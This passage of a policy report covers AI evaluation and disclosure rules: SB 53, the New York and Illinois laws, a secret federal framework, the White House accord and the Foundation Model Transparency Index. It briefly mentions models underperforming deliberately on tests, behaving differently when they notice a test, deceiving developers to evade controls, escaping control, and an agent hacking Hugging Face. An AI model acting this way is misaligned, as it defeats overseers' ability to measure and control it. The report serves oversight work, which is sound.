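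A legal duty to test would strengthen the incentive to train to the test, because a company could gain lighter regulation as well as good publicity. A secret test would reduce the problem, but Hobbhahn and colleagues note that developers can assess their own models only if they have the questions. They suggest the authorities could add hidden test sets to check for overfitting (doing well only on familiar items) and deliberate underperformance. Developers could use the public questions to estimate where their models stand relative to the threshold, and the AI Office could use the hidden ones to check models that are near it or have suspicious results. The AI Office has had the legal power to run such tests itself since August 2026.

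## Laws and agreements on publishing results

In the EU, developers send their test results to the regulator. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish results, though only in summary and only from tests the developers choose. The federal government has ordered a common test of models' hacking ability, but the test is classified and the rules around it are private.

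### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but the final law does not.

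The law applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and that this might require another law.

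Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report contains no test results. It gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
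- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else they did to follow their own safety framework

A system card that includes this information is enough, so companies can keep using a document that many of them already produce.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. A developer can therefore comply without reporting any of the seven qualities that HELM measured in 2022. For example, it does not have to disclose that its model makes more mistakes when users write in dialect.

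The safety framework is a separate document in which a large developer explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside evaluators. The developer must publish the framework and follow it, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. These rules turn a company's promises into legal duties, but they also give it a reason to be vague, because a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only to assess risks "appropriately" than if it promised a particular test with a particular threshold.

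Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions. A company may have little need to redact its prompts or scoring rules, because a summary can leave them out.

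The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, breaking the company's own framework and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's limit of 3% would be $15 million. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish the basic report.

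A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. But large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn nothing about a company's most capable model until the company releases it.

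### The case for "trust but verify"

Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, since they have much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then draw on the evidence in later laws.

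Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat the level of detail in companies' frameworks as an open question, which matters because companies have a reason to be vague.

So far the law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It gives the state no right to test a model and requires no outside audit, so officials would probably learn of a false claim from an independent researcher, an incident or an employee. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. These employees may be the best check available, since they know which tests the company ran and what it left out of the summary.

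The rules on incidents have gaps too. Loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, though regulators would surely want to know about it.

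Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations that the law directly affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, former advisory group member Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the state office that receives the companies' reports. They did the work before they moved, but readers may want to consider the moves when judging the report's trust in companies.

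### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, including its thresholds and the contents of the transparency report. They differ from California mainly in how they enforce the duty to publish.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
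| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists outside audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions that lawmakers dropped from earlier drafts.

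The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets slightly stricter requirements for frameworks than California's law. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay its costs. The office can write rules, which may include additional publication requirements, so it might be able to make developers explain how they ran each test, even without a new law.

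Illinois went further when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

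The auditor judges whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the company's tests or assess their quality, so a company that ran weak tests and described them accurately could pass. The company also makes the redactions itself, and the audit clause gives state officials access only to the redacted report.

Illinois also requires companies to provide summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make claims easier to verify. Researchers could then collect results from every developer automatically, though developers using the same file format may still run different tests.

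Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the Illinois start date for the framework and audits, but the clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it appears to apply from 2027. Large developers would then have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause few problems because California already requires one. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws effectively a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

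### The unpublished federal framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

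The White House finalized its AI framework by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework.

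Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, a company must limit its own employees' access to the model and log everyone who uses it.

The administration has offered little public argument for keeping the framework private. An official told Axios only that the government need not "broadcast" something merely because it is unclassified. The case for keeping the benchmark secret is stronger, because details of a hacking test could help attackers, and developers who knew the questions could train their models on them.

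Londoño (2026), an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he sees no reason to hide the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" or the evaluators' criteria. Without these, he argues, outsiders cannot judge whether a company won approval on merit or through political connections. The same doubt arises when the government blocks a model.

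Others have objected to the combination of secret and voluntary rules. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying this is no way to regulate such an important technology. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" will get early access to models. Smaller developers have complained about this, since a company without this information cannot plan for a review.

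Calling the framework "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Forlini reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. It then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Developers deciding whether to join the framework know the government can do this.

If every covered model undergoes the same classified test, officials will have a direct comparison between developers, which no state law provides. The public will not see the comparison, and it will not include open models, which people can download and run without their developer's safeguards.

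### The White House accord

Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
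2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that checks the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

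The companies and the White House set dates for some of these steps at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise about the board committee, saying they "will aim" to have it meet to review compliance by the same date.

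Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Under its clauses, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors report to the board committee, and the companies do not promise to publish the reports. The auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a control could pass and still be too weak. Six auditors could also use six different standards, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones, so this may change.

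State law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a large developer falsely announced that an outside auditor had checked its catastrophic-risk controls, California's Attorney General could sue it for a misleading statement.

### What independent assessors may publish

Outside evaluators already work at some of these companies under private contracts that determine what they can publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

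In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter more than a redaction, because many customers will decide whether to use a new model soon after its release.

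These terms are better than none, since a company that cannot veto a report cannot easily hide a bad result. But the company still decides which evaluators to invite and for how long. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois's audits will only partly meet this demand, because they check compliance and need not involve testing the model.

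Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need enough time and a suitable method, as well as access to a company, to produce useful results. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, and it reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A system card could truthfully report that outside experts had tested the model's biological abilities, and SB 53 would require only a summary of how far they were involved. Readers learn much more from the number of days, which is public because SecureBio disclosed it under AEF-1.

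More time would not stop models from behaving differently when they notice a test, but an assessor inside the company may also be able to examine how models behave in ordinary work.

Money and personal ties can also affect what assessors find or choose to publish. NPR reports that Accenture, a consulting firm that became an embedded evaluator at Anthropic in September, also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a business partnership. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Illinois's ban on financial interests might disqualify Accenture as Anthropic's auditor under the state's law, depending on how courts read it.

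### Disclosure without a common test

| Measure | What the public gets | When | Who publishes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries by the model's release | Developer | Attorney General, by suing; employees, by reporting violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, from 2027 | Developer | Attorney General, by suing |
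| Illinois's law | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Audit report within 30 days of receipt, from 2028 | Developer | Independent auditor with access to the full documents |
| Federal framework | Nothing | – | – | Federal officials |
| White House accord | No promised report | – | – | The company's auditor and board committee |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Findings, with narrow redactions | After Anthropic has made any redactions | METR | METR, with access similar to an employee's |
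| OpenAI's terms for four assessors | Findings, without confidential information | After any agreed delay | Each assessor | The assessors, within an agreed scope |

None of the measures that lead to publication requires developers to run the same test. Suppose two companies assess whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One reports that its model answered 60% of 200 virology questions correctly, below the company's own danger threshold of 70%. The other reports that beginners who used its model planned a laboratory procedure no better than beginners who used a search engine. Both companies could be honest and comply with all three state laws, but a reader could not tell which model is more dangerous.

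Benchmark scores also depend on the testing software, the tools the model has and the number of attempts it gets, so naming the same benchmark would not be enough to make results comparable. The state laws do not require developers to publish any of these details.

The laws limit one kind of selective reporting. A large developer must summarize all the assessments it carries out under its framework, so it cannot legally leave one out because the result was bad. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can leave a difficult test out of it.

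These reports still help hold a company to its own commitments. Raising its danger threshold would probably count as a material change, which the company has to publish and give a reason for. Anyone can then judge whether the reason is convincing, without comparing the company with a rival.

A state could require developers to run a few common tests, in addition to the ones they choose themselves, so that their results can be compared. The federal government may soon have comparable results for hacking, and it could publish the scores while keeping the questions secret. Publishing the scores would help companies and agencies defend their networks, but criminals would also learn which model to try first.

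## Audits of what developers disclose

Before any state required developers to publish reports on their models, researchers were checking what developers published voluntarily. The most thorough of these audits is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The index scores companies on the information they publish and involves no tests of their models. Two of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, also led HELM.

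### How the index scores a company

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects. A company that publishes the carbon emissions from training gets the point however high the emissions are.

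For the 2025 edition, the index team asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their flagship models. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports on six more companies it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from their public documents. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude helped with the search. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight.

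Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week for a first response, to correct mistakes or supply more information. This stage raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) also did well. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored between 26 and 46, and Mistral got 18. (The paper gives two different totals for both Anthropic and Meta. Only 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta fit its overall average of 40.69.)

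Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, with an average of 9.2 points out of 34. Midjourney and Mistral got none, but IBM got all 34, so full disclosure is possible. But disclosure may hurt some companies more than others. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and such a small model holds fewer secrets that a rival would want. Google declined to reveal its training compute because competitors could combine the figure with other facts to work out its methods.

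The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. The index team suggests that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it.

Companies that signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher on average than those that did not, but this comparison could mislead policymakers. The Code appeared midway through the study, and the index team doubts that it affected the scores. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points.

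### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 (rounded down to 40 in some accounts) in December 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported the latest change as a decline in disclosure. Transparency did decline in some respects, but much less than the averages suggest.

A change in method also accounts for much of the earlier 21-point rise. In 2023, the team searched public documents itself. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had never published before. Companies added new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

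In 2025 the indicators changed too. The team kept nine, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many became harder to meet. A company could once get a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some indicators became easier, for example by requiring companies to name only their top five sources of each kind of data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the change in criteria when it reports the fall, but not in its headline.

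The set of companies also changed, which lowered the average considerably. Based on the published scores, the nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to 49, a drop of roughly six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. The four companies scored for the first time averaged 21.5, while the five no longer included had averaged just over 60 in 2024.

Finally, scores depend on how much effort a company makes. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Companies can disclose unpublished facts in their own reports, but secretive companies may also be less willing to write one. The index team compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a downloadable model. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, which suggests that both explanations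 are partly right. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of the points they lost.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither gave this information in 2025. Meta described its rules for Llama 2's behaviour in a technical report but published no such report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part in the audit. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of those contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

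The six companies included in all three editions scored seven points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, even though the questions were harder. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while Meta lost 23 and OpenAI 13.

The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published that October, treats it as current. The edition covers models since replaced by newer ones, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and came out shortly before California's disclosure law took effect. The index team expects the next edition to show more openness about training data because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

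### Test results without the means to check them

Nine of the 100 indicators concern evaluations directly. Nearly every company publishes the results of capability tests, but few publish what an outsider would need to check them.

| What a company has to disclose | Companies that got the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those results | 2 |
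| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those results | 1 |
| Outsiders who tested the model before release, and on what terms | 2 |
| Parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Effect of safety training on risk | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce that finding | 0 |

Companies publish good capability scores because the scores help sell their models. But the index team points out that publishing results on risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

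OpenAI's system card for o3 gave detailed results, including 71% on a test of real software engineering problems, and the company pointed to evaluation code it had released for anyone to use. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index team gave OpenAI the points for publishing results but not for making them reproducible, because the code did not cover every test. For example, it seemed to leave out a simulated computer network used to measure hacking ability.

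IBM got the point for reproducible capability tests with a less detailed answer. It stated in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* that all its benchmarks were open and that common software, such as EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, could recreate the results. Recreating them would also require the software's version and settings. LLaMA's scores on the same MMLU questions differed by 15 points between the Harness and HELM, so a link to a well-known program does not guarantee that others can reproduce a result. The count of two companies with reproducible tests may therefore be too high.

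A company's total score is a weak measure of how well it reports its tests, because the nine evaluation indicators make up less than a tenth of that score. Readers can use the published scores to count these indicators separately.

| Company | Total score | Points on the nine evaluation indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 |
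| OpenAI | 35 | 4 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 |

Writer's total score is twice OpenAI's, but it earned only half as many points as OpenAI on evaluation. Writer did well by disclosing facts such as its training costs and how its staff are organised, which matter for other purposes. Google, with the fifth-highest total, got no more evaluation points than xAI. A regulator interested in testing should therefore use the individual indicators rather than the overall ranking.

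### One indicator in detail

Indicator 46 covers the overlap between a developer's training data and the data it uses to test capabilities. To get the point, the developer must report this overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes, and describe in general how it measured the overlap.

The index team gives companies a fictional example of a good answer. In it, a developer uses n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words in the training data and the tests. The developer reports an overlap of 1.6% for HumanEval and between 3% and 9% for three other tests.

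A reader can use such a figure to work out how much memorization could have inflated a score. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test and 9% of the items were in its training data. In the worst case, it got all of those right only because it had seen them. Its accuracy on the other items would then be:

(0.80 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.78

Memorizing those items could therefore have added at most two percentage points. If the overlap were 50%, the same calculation would give 60%, and the published score would be much less convincing. The calculation covers only the overlap the developer found, and n-gram matching can miss reworded questions.

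IBM published scores on 12 benchmarks for this part of the index, including 89.73% on HumanEval. For indicator 46, it said it had not measured overlap for its Granite 3 models but would do so in a technical report on Granite 4. The index team gave it no point, since readers learn nothing about the published scores from a promise. OpenAI, which gave no information, and the other 11 companies also got no point.

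Under this rule, a company that reported the overlap for 11 of 12 benchmarks would score zero, so a zero does not prove that a company has disclosed nothing. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, an earlier survey published in 2024 by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, used a broader criterion and found that nine of 30 developers made overlap information available. Five published figures and their method, and four released their training data so that others could measure the overlap. The survey included some developers that the index does not cover, so the two studies do not show that reporting stopped in between.

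Outsiders usually cannot fill this gap, because they do not have the training data. Even developers that let anyone download their models rarely provide enough information about that data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Overlap is therefore a good candidate for legally required disclosure, since only the developer can measure it and market pressure has not made companies report it.

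### Audits of other documents

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues, covers many more documents than the index but a narrower subject. The researchers compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models against 183 later sources, looking for evaluations of social effects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. They also interviewed developers.

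They found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academic and non-profit researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. Outsiders can fill gaps in developers' reporting when a question can be answered by sending prompts to a model, which is how HELM measured bias in 2022, but they can't learn this way where the training data came from or how much the people who labelled it were paid. Developers told the researchers that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them, which fits the higher scores of business-focused companies in the index.

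*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes wide differences in what developers report about third-party audits, even between audits of the same company's models. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods.

Developers may also choose what readers learn about these tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it has the final say on which parts of an outside evaluator's report go into its system cards. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give four assessors more freedom to publish independently. For older system cards, a checklist can confirm that they mention an outside evaluation, but not that they summarize it fairly.

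Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of the reports that California's SB 53 has required since January 2026. The closest work is *Silent Revision* (2026), which is about measuring undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to these frameworks. Researchers can look for unannounced edits by comparing saved copies of a framework. Checking whether a summary of a risk assessment is complete would be harder, because the full assessment is usually private.

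### Formats that would make reports comparable

Audits are slow partly because every company arranges its reports differently. The 2025 index took a year to complete and covered only 13 companies. Several researchers have proposed standard formats, which would make missing information easier to spot.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting evaluations in system cards and similar documents. It starts with tests of chemical and biological dangers. A developer that follows it explains how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, how they graded the answers, and how well people do on the same test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites STREAM as one basis for its evaluation indicators.

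Expert scores can change the meaning of a result. If a company reports that its model answered 60% of virology questions correctly, readers need to know whether expert virologists get 40% or 90%. STREAM does not make companies use the same questions, so it would not support a ranking, but readers could judge whether each company's test was serious.

*Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, proposes "Fairness Cards" that describe how a model was tested, whereas ordinary model cards describe the model itself. Each card includes the types of prompt, how much the results varied between runs and settings, and how often the model refused to answer. Software produced the paper's first example, a card for a small Qwen model, from a structured data file. A program could search many such files and list which developers left out a particular fact.

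A shared schema would extend this idea to all test results. It is a fixed set of labelled fields that everyone fills in, and for a benchmark score it would need at least:

- the exact versions of the model, the benchmark and the testing software
- the prompts, the number of worked examples and the temperature
- the number of items and of attempts at each one
- any model used as a judge
- the measured overlap with the training data

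With these fields, a reader who found LLaMA's conflicting MMLU scores would see that they came from different software. The schema would stop people from treating the gap as a difference between models, though it would not show which score was better. Illinois could adopt such a schema for the machine-readable summaries that its law requires.

The index provides some evidence that a template makes reports more uniform. In 2025, for the first time, the team gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator. The companies' answers became more alike, and IBM's followed the format of the examples almost everywhere. A template also shows companies exactly what earns a point, so scores may improve after its introduction partly because companies get better at filling in the form.

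### Disclosure scores and safety

A developer can get a high disclosure score without having a good model. IBM's Granite 3 scored 8.12% on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, and IBM got the point for capability tests by publishing this and its other results, regardless of how good they were. This is how a transparency measure should work, but a buyer who took IBM's disclosure score of 95 as a measure of quality would be misled.

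IBM received all five points in the risk category. The *IBM Transparency Report* names seven risks, including violence, discrimination and the leaking of personal information, but does not specifically mention cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The index gives one point for a complete list of the risks a company considered, so a company that considered few can still earn it. A short list also makes the next point easier to earn, because the company has to publish test results for only a majority of the listed risks.

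IBM tested for these risks with its own benchmark, AttaQ, on which a higher score is safer. IBM withholds any model that averages below 0.8, and its published results average about 0.85. Outsiders can see that the model met IBM's standard and can download the prompts. No indicator measures whether the test is hard enough or whether 0.8 is a sensible limit.

A company can get a point for disclosing a questionable practice. IBM stated that two leaderboard providers, including Chatbot Arena, privately share early results with it, and that it can then choose not to publish them. Singh and colleagues criticized this kind of selection. IBM's disclosure is useful to readers and deserves the point, but the leaderboard can still mislead people who have not read IBM's report.

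Some points depend on debatable judgements. One indicator calls for a comparison of a model's risks before and after safety training. IBM replied that it does not measure risk before this training because the model cannot yet follow the instructions in the tests. IBM got the point for this explanation, and the paper then lists it among three companies that publish evaluations of how well their safety measures work. IBM gave the same answer on the next indicator, about reproducing such an evaluation, but did not get the point.

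Stanford CRFM and HAI have partnerships with IBM and Google. The index team says the partnerships did not influence the scores. One doubtful point out of 95 is no sign of favouritism. The team publishes every answer with its reasons, so anyone can find a mistake like this.

A low score does not prove danger either. If a company tested its models carefully but published nothing, its score would not distinguish it from a company that ran no tests. Outsiders would have equally little evidence about both companies, and that lack of evidence is itself a reason for a regulator to ask questions.

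Assessing safety requires judging what the documents contain. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index attempts this, and no company scored above a C+ in the edition covered by WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A company that loosens its danger threshold keeps its point in the Transparency Index as long as it publishes the new threshold clearly. Safety grades involve more personal judgement than a checklist, and the reviewers still depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

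## What happened after results were published

Publishing a bad test result makes a model safer only if a developer, a customer or a regulator acts on it. Evidence on whether this happens with foundation models is recent and limited. Economists have studied public ratings of restaurants and hospitals for much longer, but other researchers have disputed their best-known result.

### How often developers respond

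*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for company and government responses to third-party evaluations. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings.

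Most of these findings did not require a response, so the researchers narrowed them down. They kept the 211 that included adverse test results for an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard. They used the developers' own published safety frameworks to judge what counts as a hazard, so a company can hardly object that the standard is unfamiliar. However, this approach would probably exclude harms the frameworks don't cover, such as worse answers for people who write in dialect. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

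For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. The company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It had to document the change publicly and say explicitly that the finding had prompted it. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86.0%).

Suppose an evaluator shows that a certain phrasing gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The company's response counts if it announces that it has added a filter because of the evaluator's report. The response does not count if the company only thanks the evaluator and promises to keep improving, or if it adds the same filter without announcing it, even though the unannounced filter protects the public just as well.

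The 86% is therefore the share of serious findings with no adequate public response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. Companies have reasons to keep a fix quiet, since crediting a report means admitting the fault, and describing a filter can help people get around it. They also have reasons to fix faults without public pressure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as protection against blind spots, among other things. If half of the 154 findings led to uncredited fixes, the true response rate would be 57% rather than 14%.

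The count can also overstate the effect of publication. Developers replace their models often and might have made some of the 25 credited changes anyway. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group of similar faults that evaluators found but did not publish, which this study lacks.

Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on public reports, because they can't tell whether a fault was fixed or ignored. The paper compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Even just requiring companies to answer each serious finding in writing would show how many of the 86% were fixed without any public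 report and how many were not acted on.

Governments did little in response to the findings. The researchers documented some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. Few public bodies had the power to do more during the study period. The EU's AI Office, for example, could not enforce its rules until August 2026, the month it ended.

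### A government test of four chatbots

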